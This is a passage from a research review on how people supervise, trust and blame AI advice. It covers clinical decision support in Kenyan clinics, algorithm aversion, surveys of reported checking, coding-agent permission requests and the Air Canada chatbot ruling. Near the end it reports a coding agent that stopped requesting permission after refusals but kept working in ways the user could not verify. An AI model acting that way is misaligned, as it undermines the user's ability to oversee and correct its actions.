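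The records show that experienced users supervise the agent differently, but not whether they still catch as many errors. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare how many of the agent's bad actions new and experienced users stopped. Programmers can also test code before they release it, as Anthropic notes, but doctors can't test whether a prescription works before a patient takes it.

### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

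Doctors dismissed software warnings long before language models. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts in prescribing software. Here too, the rate alone doesn't show that doctors were careless, because a doctor may have good reason to prescribe a combination that sets off an alert. But software that interrupts her for every such combination also gets her used to dismissing alerts, including serious ones.

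Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, used a language model to advise its clinicians. Most are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after three years of training and an internship. In the first version of the system, they had to click a button to get advice from GPT-4o. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had requested this advice. In 62% of those visits, the clinician changed nothing in response.

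The physicians judged the advice harmful in 115 visits (7.8%). Clinicians left the harmful advice out of their notes in 48 of these and adopted it at least partly in the other 67, a catch rate of 42%. Usage records can rarely provide such a figure, and here a panel of physicians had to grade the advice afterwards. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had come to harm. The catch rate also depends on who grades the advice. Penda's own team found no unsafe advice in an audit of 100 visits, where a rate of 7.8% would have produced about eight cases, so the two groups almost certainly applied different standards.

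*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which runs automatically. Each time a clinician finishes a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the model checks what she has written so far. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell means a moderate concern, which she can open or ignore. Only a red result, for a probable or serious harm, interrupts her. She must acknowledge its message but can leave her decision unchanged.

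Much of the work went into deciding when to interrupt clinicians. Penda first considered running the check only when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the treatment, and it was awkward to take it back. Early red alerts also appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold. The green tick was useful because without it clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

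From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the model ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. In the first weeks, clinicians with the tool ended 35% to 40% of visits with a red result unresolved, about the same as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the checks faster, arranged for respected colleagues to coach the others, and showed each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's. The rate among clinicians with the tool fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%.

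Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then graded a sample of the visits. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it. In the first weeks, clinicians with the tool had made only 4% fewer treatment errors, which could be due to chance. The faster software and the coaching were introduced at about the same time, so either could have caused the later improvement.

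The last colour shown in a visit, or recorded silently, did track the physicians' judgement:

| Final result | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The physicians judged the treatment to be wrong in a third of the visits that the model marked green, so by their judgment clinicians could not rely on green as clearance. However, when two physicians graded the same visit, they agreed only modestly. Ranking clinicians by how many red results they leave unresolved also risks rewarding them for following the model even when it is wrong. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

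Because physicians who grade written notes can mistake better notes for better care, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured what happened to patients in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Their trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI decision support tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Reviewers rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. So few treatments failed in either group that even a real improvement in decisions would be hard to detect in patients' recovery.

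The trial also provides the most detailed record of how clinicians respond to such alerts. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. They rejected the old drug alerts outright more often, but each of those warned about a single prescription and could not be partly followed.

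The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these were responses to sound advice, since only 82 alerts gave doubtful or unsafe advice. The tool interrupts only for serious concerns and is usually right, so the more common failure in these clinics was underreliance. But the earlier safety review found that clinicians also adopted more than half of the harmful advice, so getting them to follow the tool more often would not be safe by itself.

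### Screeners who overrode faulty scores

Professionals can do better when they have information of their own. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A statistical model gave each report a risk score, but for a time a technical fault corrupted some of its inputs, so the workers saw incorrect scores. The researchers could work out the intended scores afterwards. This made the study close to an experiment with planted errors, but with real families and workers who didn't know about the fault.

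The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so a badly wrong score could conflict with what they already knew. The system gave them only a number, whereas a language model would also have given reasons for the wrong score, and the county's records can't show whether those reasons would have persuaded the workers.

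### What people ask and what they remember asking

Unlike the child-welfare workers, who knew that a score was part of each decision, people who use a chatbot for personal matters may not notice how much they hand over to it. In *LLMs as Oracles* (September 2026), Cheng, Lam and colleagues compared what 52 people believed about their use of ChatGPT or Claude with 140,834 messages from their own histories. The participants first ranked the ways they used the model, and another model then sorted their messages into eight roles. In four roles, users ask for a judgement, such as whether a manager was unfair or which job to take. In the other four, they ask for help with their own thinking, such as a list of options.

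Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named the role they most often gave the model. Across the group, having the model make a decision came fourth in people's own rankings but first in their messages. When a role that hands judgement to the model was among someone's three most frequent, they had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 48% of the time, compared with 17% for roles that support the user's own thinking. Requests for the model's judgement also grew as a share of the messages between late 2022 and August 2026. After seeing the analysis, 23 people thought they used AI more than they would like, and 25 thought the amount was about right.

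Participants may have misremembered, or they may have understood the roles differently from how the model applied them when sorting their messages, although 51 of the 52 accepted its analysis as accurate. They were also an unusual group, since only 139 of the 932 people who began the screening survey qualified, partly because they already used AI for personal questions, and 52 finished. Cheng and colleagues also count a request to write a text message as handing over judgement, which many people would call saving time. Their records end with the conversation, so they don't show whether someone who asked about leaving her job acted on the answer.

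## Experiments on trust and reputation after an error

Records that end with the conversation also can't show what people do after learning that the advice was wrong, such as whether they stop using the system, distrust similar systems, or blame the person who approved its answer. Researchers studied these reactions before language models were in common use, starting with responses to simple forecasting formulas.

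### Watching a model make mistakes

In the first of five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people played an admissions officer. They forecast how well business students had done relative to their classmates, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same application data. One group went straight to the choice described below. The others first went through 15 students, either seeing the model's forecasts, making their own, or doing both. After each forecast they saw the student's true rank, from 0 to 100.

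Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five points of the correct value. The model's forecasts were worth $1.78 on average, and the participants' own were worth $1.38. Neither was very accurate, since even the model came within five points only about 18% of the time.

People who had seen the model's forecasts chose the model less often than people who hadn't. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce their willingness to bet on their own forecasts. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts had watched the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. The pattern was similar when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which they made almost twice as much error as the model.

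Confidence ratings help explain why people avoided the model after seeing it err. In the first experiment, people rated their confidence in the model at a little over 3 out of 5 if they hadn't seen its forecasts, and at about 2.5 if they had. The lower rating was roughly equal to their confidence in themselves, and most people who rated the two equally bet on the human. Self-regard can't be the whole reason, because seeing the model err also made people less willing to choose it in another experiment, where the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

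### The effect of a little control

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model when they could change its forecasts. The researchers told 288 participants that a model for predicting school students' maths results was off by 17.5 points on average. When participants had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them. This rose to 76% when they could move each forecast by up to ten points, and to 73% when they could replace ten of the twenty forecasts.

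Participants who could move each forecast by up to ten points moved it by only 4.7 on average. They forecast more accurately than the group with the all-or-nothing choice because far more of them used the model. In a further experiment, the size of the allowed adjustment had little effect on whether people chose to use the model. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecast but cared less about how much. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

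This helped the participants because the model forecast better than they did. But the result doesn't depend on the model being good. Doctors who can edit a model's prescriptions may accept the system more readily, whether or not it prescribes well. The same may be true of human advisers, since people in a supplementary experiment also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could change them.

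Later research has narrowed the idea of algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people relied on friends more than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes, and followed a doctor's advice about an operation more often than a computer's. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) pooled 163 studies and found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and don't think the decision calls for personal treatment. Otherwise they tend to prefer the person. The review concerns preferences between advisers, so it does little to confirm or challenge the 2015 finding about errors.

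### Which errors do the most damage

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people bet on whether an AI's answers were right after seeing its stated confidence. A few confidently wrong answers damaged trust, which recovered very slowly, and people then did worse at betting. Participants learned the result of each bet, but someone who asks a chatbot about a painkiller usually doesn't find out whether the answer was right, so a confident error may raise their trust instead.

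Errors on easy tasks also seem to reduce trust more than errors on hard ones. In a 2006 experiment by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, people lost more trust in an automated aid when it failed at tasks they could easily do themselves. They may infer that a system that fails at something simple can't be relied on for anything hard. That inference is risky for language models, because a model can miscount the letters in a word and still read a contract well.

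Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) varied only the order of an image classifier's errors. People who knew the subject trusted the classifier less for the rest of the session when the errors came early, but adjusted their trust as they went along when the right answers came first. Novices relied on the classifier too much because they didn't know enough to notice its errors.

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *When Robots Say No* that several studies of robots have found that trust falls faster than it builds. Even so, a poor system can gain trust if people miss most of its errors. Suppose a user's trust rises by one point after each answer that looks right and drops by ten after each error she notices. If 25 of 100 answers are wrong and she notices 30% of those, she sees 7.5 errors and 92.5 apparently good answers, and her trust rises by 17.5 points. If she notices 40%, it falls by ten.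 The numbers are invented, but under any such rule each missed error raises her trust.

Experiments with current language models mostly measure what people say they would do. Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez (2026), in *AI Hallucinations in Tourism*, showed 1,004 people travel itineraries from ChatGPT, some with invented or false details. These errors made people rate an itinerary as less accurate. People who thought it less accurate also found it less useful and less trustworthy, and were less inclined to follow it. The errors had no significant effect on intentions beyond their effect through these judgements.

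In a second experiment with 241 people, participants intended to follow the advice more after a trip with a good outcome than after one with a bad outcome, and less still when false information had led to the bad outcome. Learning from outcomes is sensible, but it can mislead. A traveller whose itinerary contains a false opening time may have a pleasant day anyway and conclude that the advice was fine.

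### Why people can be both averse and too trusting

Trust may fall only when people notice an error, which would explain why people avoid a superior forecasting model after a few mistakes but accept four fifths of a chatbot's wrong answers. Dietvorst's participants saw the true rank after every forecast, so they could not miss the errors. Most of Shaw and Nave's participants never learned which of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

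Other experiments support this explanation. In the heart-sound trial, few doctors mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and their trust in it fell only slightly. The novices in Nourani's experiment kept relying on a classifier whose errors they couldn't see. Programmers were better at finding a silent error just after a visible failure, although that comparison is based on very few tasks.

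It is less clear what people do after noticing an error. Feedback and a bonus made Shaw and Nave's participants more selective about the chatbot's answers. If they had become averse to the chatbot, they would have rejected more of its correct answers too. But this result covers only the problems on which participants consulted the chatbot, so some may have avoided it on others.

It probably also matters whether people choose once or case by case. Dietvorst's participants had to accept or reject the model for a whole series of forecasts, so a person who distrusted one forecast in five may have given up the other four. A chatbot user can accept or reject each answer separately, see the reasons given for it and, on a puzzle, sometimes check them.

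People may keep using an AI even after they notice an error. Rejón-Guardia and colleagues cite work by Christensen and others in which some travellers identified false information but continued, apparently because the AI seemed neutral. They may have been right to do so if they could correct the mistake and the rest of the plan was useful.

The experiments are fairly good evidence that people rarely lose trust over errors they miss, but much weaker evidence that missed errors explain the whole difference between the two sets of results. A direct test would give everyone the same wrong answers from a current model, reveal the errors to a randomly chosen half, and record how often each half accepted the model's later answers. Shaw and Nave ran a similar test, but the people who got feedback also got the bonus.

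### Apologies, explanations and compensation

Chatbots apologise readily when a user points out a mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people which chatbot apologies they preferred. Participants read conversations in which a user objected to an invented citation, a wrong reservation time or career advice based on her sex. They chose between a bare "I'm sorry", an apology that explained the cause, and one that acknowledged the harm.

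People generally preferred explanations, but they preferred an acknowledgement of harm after the biased career advice and had no clear preference after the invented citation. They said they would be more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong reservation time than after either of the other errors. Each kind of error appeared in only one story, so the difference may come from the stories rather than the kind of error.

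The experiment measured which apologies people preferred, not whether an apology led anyone to rely on the chatbot again. Alice had also noticed every error, and the chatbot always corrected it, so the results apply only after the hardest part of oversight is over. In one explanation, the chatbot says that it produces answers from patterns in its training data without checking them as it goes. If Alice believes this, she has a reason to trust it less and should check its next citation too.

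Webb and colleagues tracked players' trust in a robot teammate during a firefighting game. Halfway through, the robot refused to help. It told half of the 38 players only that it was busy, and the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. Average trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5 in both groups. By the end, it had recovered to 7.9 among players who had heard the reason and 6.2 among the others.

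The robot's explanation cleared up a misunderstanding because it had a good reason for refusing, whereas a model that recommends the wrong dose has no such reason. The robot also went back to helping straight afterwards, which may be why trust partly recovered even among players who were told nothing. A longer questionnaire, filled in before and after the game, shows less benefit from the explanation: trust fell by 5.8 points with it and 6.4 without it. The two falls are almost the same size, although Webb and colleagues stress that only the second was statistically significant.

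Other research on robots has found no clearly best way to repair trust. Webb and colleagues cite a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations, and an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the four restored trust to its original level after repeated failures. Compensation may please people more at first, but in work that Ashktorab and colleagues cite, an apology with an acknowledgement and an explanation improved trust and willingness to return more than compensation alone did.

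Studies disagree about whether a system should accept blame for an error. In one, a robot kept more trust by admitting an internal fault than by shifting the blame, while in another, the most effective explanation was an outside cause. Kim and Song's results suggest that humanlike agents regain more trust by accepting blame, and machinelike agents by placing it elsewhere. *When customers know it's AI* argues that a humanlike manner has its own risk, because customers may see a moving apology as a new breach of trust when they learn that an AI wrote it.

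These studies mostly treat recovered trust as success. If the model still makes the same errors at the same rate, an apology that restores trust can also restore overreliance. Restoring trust is good for the user when the model has improved or when she had overreacted to the error.

### Damage to the firm and to other AI systems

When a shop's AI assistant gives bad advice, the shop can lose the customer as well as the customer's trust in the assistant. Nordqvist (2026), in *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust*, reports an experiment that Abbas, Junaid and Smerat published in August 2026. They had 590 consumers in 15 European countries read about an assistant that gave either accurate or false product advice. Those who read about false advice scored 4.48 on a measure of violated expectations, compared with 2.18 for those who read about accurate advice.

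Participants who felt more let down were more sceptical and thought the assistant less competent. The more their trust fell, the less they intended to use the assistant again or buy the product, and the more inclined they were to speak badly of it. Once the researchers accounted for the change in trust, the false advice had no significant further effect on these intentions. As with the itineraries, the researchers assigned the error at random but not the feelings that followed, so the order of the steps is partly an assumption. Participants also reported only what they intended to do and did not actually buy anything.

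Some participants also saw a notice about how the system worked, but this did not significantly soften their reaction. In 25 interviews before the experiment, consumers who had experienced such errors generally cared more about changes to prevent another error than about an apology. The researchers didn't test any of the changes they recommend.

A failure can also damage the reputation of systems that had no part in it. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 experiments with 3,724 people on mistakes in government services. An algorithm's failure led people to expect failure from another algorithm more than an official's failure led them to expect it from another official. The researchers traced this to a belief that algorithms are more alike than people are. That belief is partly correct for two assistants built on the same language model, where an error in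 one is evidence about the other, but an error is much weaker evidence about an unrelated system.

*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) found across eight experiments that consumers reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm had caused harm than when a person had. People saw the algorithm as having less of a mind and therefore less responsibility. If this holds, and an error by one firm's system also lowers trust in other firms' systems, a firm that deploys a carelessly built system avoids some of the blame while damaging the reputation of firms with better ones.

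But Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi also found that people were harsher when the algorithm seemed human, learned from data, did a subjective task or interacted with the customer. A chatbot that gives career advice fits all four descriptions. Firms that use language models therefore shouldn't count on the leniency people showed toward simpler software, though the experiments were run too early to test such chatbots.

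### Blame for the human reviewer

If a model writes a wrong prescription and a doctor approves it, both have made a mistake. In experiments, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about similar cases, in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had erred, people blamed that one. When both had erred, people blamed the machine less than the human.

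The anthropologist Madeleine Elish had already named this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident and protect the reputation of the technology, even if the operator had little control over it. She draws on histories of accidents, which show that this happens but not how often. The car experiments make it more credible that ordinary people would assign blame this way, although a doctor with forty prescriptions to approve may have much less control than a driver with a steering wheel.

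Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI's finding affects a radiologist's liability. Laypeople acting as jurors read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the same missed brain bleed, about 73% sided against the radiologist if an AI had flagged it, and 50% if the AI had missed it too. For the same missed cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%.

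Some of that difference is reasonable, because a warning gives the radiologist a reason to look again. But jurors see only the overrides that went wrong. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and 90 of the flags are false alarms. If a radiologist correctly dismisses all 90 but also dismisses a real bleed, jurors will judge her on the bleed alone, knowing the AI was right. Her safest course is to act on every flag, even if many patients then have tests they don't need.

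In the brain-bleed case, fewer participants sided against the radiologist who had overruled the AI when they also knew how often the AI raised false alarms. A hospital that records this rate could therefore protect careful radiologists, who would have less reason to accept flags they believe are wrong. A written case lacks the witnesses and deliberation of a trial, so the percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts.

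## Surveys of trust and reported checking

The jurors, shoppers and travellers in these experiments reacted to cases that researchers wrote. Surveys reach far more people and cover the AI in their own lives.

### Trust in AI, in an organisation and in a product

The widest of these surveys, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran it with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI. KPMG paid part of the cost, but the university team did the research independently. The respondents came from online panels, and half had a university education. University-educated people trust AI more than others do, so the totals probably overstate trust in the wider population.

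Each person read about one kind of AI, chosen at random, and then answered the question "How willing are you to trust" it.

| | Willing | Neither | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in healthcare | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| AI in general | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| Generative AI | 44% | 19% | 37% |
| AI in hiring and promotion | 42% | 19% | 39% |
| All four together | 46% | 19% | 35% |

Gillespie and colleagues' headline finding is that 54% of people are wary of trusting AI. That figure combines the 35% who were unwilling to trust it with the 19% who chose the neutral answer. More people were willing to trust AI than unwilling.

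Trust in the organisations that use AI varied more. In advanced economies, at least 78% of people had moderate or high confidence in universities and healthcare institutions to develop and use AI in the public's interest. The share was 64% for big technology companies, 60% for businesses such as banks and retailers, and 58% for governments. In the researchers' statistical model, confidence in these organisations, combined with the belief that current laws are adequate, predicted trust in AI far more strongly than expected benefits did (a coefficient of 0.62 compared with 0.23). This result doesn't establish which came first, since people who like AI may think better of the companies that make it. A patient asked about her hospital's AI may well be thinking mostly about the hospital, whose reputation is weak evidence of how often the AI is wrong.

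Trust in a particular product is different again. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of surveyed software practitioners who use coding agents said they were more likely to grant an agent's request if they trusted the tool or its vendor. But one practitioner said in an interview, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". This practitioner seems to have meant that the tool was good enough to use, which someone can believe while still wanting to check it.

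### Concern about AI's spread

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The question doesn't mention trust. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The margin of error for the whole sample is 1.8 percentage points.

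In 2021, only 37% were more concerned. According to Pew Research Center (2026), that year's question had a longer introduction and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The wording probably made little difference, because the present question produced almost the same result (38%) in December 2022. By the following summer, about eight months after ChatGPT's release, 52% were more concerned.

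The total has barely changed since 2023, but the share who were more concerned rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

The rise in concern about AI doesn't show that people have become more doubtful about what models tell them. People can also be concerned because AI works well. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. A worker who fears that a model will replace her presumably thinks it can do much of her job.

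### Stakes and human reviewers

In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 what role AI should play in various tasks. Majorities accepted at least a small role in forecasting the weather (74%), searching for financial crimes (70%), developing medicines (66%) and identifying criminal suspects (61%). Fewer than half (46%) accepted one in mental health support. About two thirds wanted AI to have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73% wanted none in advising people about their faith.

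High stakes alone can't explain this pattern, because misidentifying a suspect can put an innocent person in prison. People seem more willing to accept AI for analysing large amounts of data than for personal matters. They may also be thinking about who would be harmed by an error, as few expect to be a suspect themselves. The phrase "at least a small role" could also mean anything from sorting files to naming the culprit.

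Trust in the Melbourne results also didn't simply fall as the stakes rose. Healthcare AI was the most trusted kind in 42 of the 47 countries, although a wrong diagnosis usually does more harm than badly written text. Gillespie and colleagues suggest this is because people see a direct benefit in better diagnosis and already trust doctors. The descriptions may also have contributed, since respondents read that healthcare AI serves to "improve the diagnosis of disease" and that the hiring system also predicts which employees are likely to quit.

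The healthcare and hiring descriptions both said that a professional used the AI to inform a decision, so the presence of a human can't explain the ten-point gap in trust between the two systems. People also trusted the hiring system no more than generative AI, whose description mentioned no professional.

When asked directly, though, 84% of respondents agreed that they would be more willing to trust a system that lets people correct, override or challenge its output. Seven of the eight safeguards listed, including staff training and a right to opt out of having one's data used, drew between 82% and 86% agreement. Respondents could agree to each safeguard without giving anything up, so the 84% figure is weak evidence of how much they value human override compared with other protections, or with a faster or cheaper service. The survey item was also about the power to intervene, and a reviewer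 with that power can still miss most errors.

Gillespie and colleagues asked people to choose the most acceptable division between humans and AI for managers' decisions about hiring, promotion, pay and the allocation of work.

| Human share of the decision | AI share | Chose this |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 14% |
| 75% | 25% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 25% | 75% | 10% |
| 0% | 100% | 2% |

Very few people wanted AI to decide alone, and 59% wanted humans to have at least three quarters of the decision, but it is hard to say what three quarters of a decision means in practice. A manager who approves an AI's shortlist has the final say on every name, so a company could truthfully tell its staff that a person makes every hiring decision even if the AI determines nearly all of them. In the University of Washington's hiring experiment, participants mostly chose the candidates the AI favoured.

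### Employees who skip the check

In the Melbourne survey, 66% of employees who use AI said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it. The question was "At your work, how often have you…", followed by a list that included "Relied on AI output without evaluating the information". The 66% includes 24% who answered "rarely". The other 42% answered sometimes, often or very often, which is a better estimate of how many make a habit of it.

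About half of employees also said that they critically engage with AI most of the time or always, for instance by verifying its output. Someone who checks nearly everything but once pasted in a summary unread belongs both in this group and among those who have used AI output without checking it. Skipping the check is reasonable for a suggested meeting title but not for a patient's dose. The researchers didn't ask what was at stake, so it is unclear how many of the unchecked outputs were lapses.

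People later noticed what they believed were errors in some of the unchecked work. Fifty-six percent said they had made mistakes at work because of AI, again including those who answered "rarely". The figure excludes mistakes that nobody discovered.

In another statistical model, which adjusted for knowledge of AI and other factors, employees who trusted AI more said they engaged with it less critically. Those who knew more about AI reported more critical engagement. Both results fit the idea that people trust AI instead of checking it, but they come from one questionnaire, and people who like to appear careful may report both low trust and frequent checking.

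### What makes practitioners look closer

A study by Salerno and colleagues, published in October 2026, gives more detail about one kind of checking, how people respond to permission requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. They recruited through their own contacts, Reddit and social media. More than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. People with strong opinions about permissions may also have been more likely to take part.

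Of the 107 respondents, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Many said they look at only part of a request, such as the file name (31.8%).

The type of action was the most common reason for looking closer, with 76.6% saying they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges. 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Fewer (30.8%) said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Familiarity had the opposite effect on 33.6%, who said they had become less careful over time.

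| Response | Request or circumstance | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| | An isolated environment | 82.2% |
| | Clearly limited access | 81.3% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| | An action that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
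| | Full administrator rights | 56.1% |

These rules of thumb are sensible, but they work only when the danger is visible in the request, and a command to run a script can hide it. The rules can also conflict. Opening a password file is both read-only access, which nearly everyone favours, and access to sensitive data, which most people say they would never allow. A practitioner who notices only the word "read" may approve the request.

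Practitioners also differ in when they supervise. Most (69.2%) said they interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 50.5% set limits beforehand. But 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. One described facing a three-hour deadline and deciding to read nothing, test the code afterwards and ship it if it worked.

Refusing a request can also leave a practitioner unsure of what she has stopped. After one interviewee turned down several requests from a coding agent, it stopped asking but carried on with the task, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. They also warn tool makers against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because people may have been tired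 or in a hurry. An agent that learned from those approvals to ask less often would be treating a tired user's decisions as lasting permission.

### Regret after following AI's advice

Most surveys measure trust before or during use. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports on a survey by the company SmartCustomer about what happened afterwards. Some consumers regretted following AI's advice about what to buy, and most thought AI companies were at least partly responsible for the integrity of the sources behind product recommendations.

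This commercial survey deserves less weight than Pew's or Melbourne's, because a company that pays for a survey can choose the questions and publicise the most striking answers. Regret is also an uncertain measure of bad advice. People also regret purchases that friends and shop assistants recommended, so a regret rate for AI means little without one for other advisers. A regret rate also doesn't capture bad advice that shoppers never noticed.

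### Why people distrust AI and still use it

About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, and roughly one in four used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). While 52% are more concerned than excited about AI, the totals alone don't show that these are the same people who use chatbots, so they don't establish that people rely on something they distrust.

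In the Melbourne survey, 66% of people used AI "on a regular basis", which included using it every few months, but only 38% used it weekly or daily. The 35% who were unwilling to trust AI surely include some of these weekly or daily users, though the percentages alone don't require any overlap. People who trusted AI more also tended to use it more (a correlation of 0.48), so the heaviest users are not, on the whole, the most distrustful.

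Some people have reservations about AI and still use it. In Pew's 2025 survey, 73% of respondents were willing to let AI help with daily tasks at least a little, and 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, so at least 34% said both. Those answers don't contradict each other, and only 13% were willing to let AI help "a lot".

People may also have different systems in mind when they answer the two questions. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 90% of respondents used social media, but 47% didn't know that it uses AI. Someone who says she wants more control over AI may be thinking of a bank's credit score or fake videos, not the chatbot she asks for recipes, so her answer is poor evidence that she wants more approval prompts.

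People don't need to trust AI much to use it. Among employees, trust hardly predicted how often they used AI in a statistical model that also included their knowledge of it, their employer's support and other factors (a coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.46 for knowledge). Drafts that often contain errors can still save time if they are quick to correct. Almost half of employees also worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI.

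In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% by 2024, while the share of employees using it at work rose from 54% to 67%. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that more people had encountered fabricated answers and adjusted their expectations. If they are right, some of the earlier trust was excessive, and losing it could lead people to check more.

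People probably overstate how much they check AI output because of social desirability, the wish to give a respectable answer. Gillespie and colleagues warn that employees may underreport careless use even in an anonymous survey. Still, 57% admitted that they had hidden their use of AI or presented its work as their own.

Honest respondents can still misjudge their own vigilance. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, about 75 of the 107 (70.1%) said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 51 said they read the requests carefully, so at least 24 claimed close attention without claiming careful reading. Perhaps they meant that they look closely at the few requests that seem risky. Similarly, 73.0% of the wider sample said they fully understood what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves to a researcher, described partial understanding or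 none. It is easy to agree with a survey statement, and people in Yan's experiment felt highly in control even as they approved much of the assistant's overreach.

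## Case reports: errors, liability and the organisations' responses

People may not realise how little they were checking until an error costs somebody money. Court decisions and companies' own accounts record who paid for some of these errors, and sometimes what the organisation changed.

### Wrong refund advice from an airline's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. He booked a flight, but employees later told him that the airline didn't allow applications after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the small-claims dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

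Moffatt could have caught the error. Deeth Williams Wall's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* notes that the chatbot's answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which contradicted the answer. Most people in the experiments on citations did not open such links. According to Business Law Today's summary, the tribunal's view was that consumers can't be expected to check one part of a website against another.

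Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Thompson (2024) reports damages of $650.88 in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

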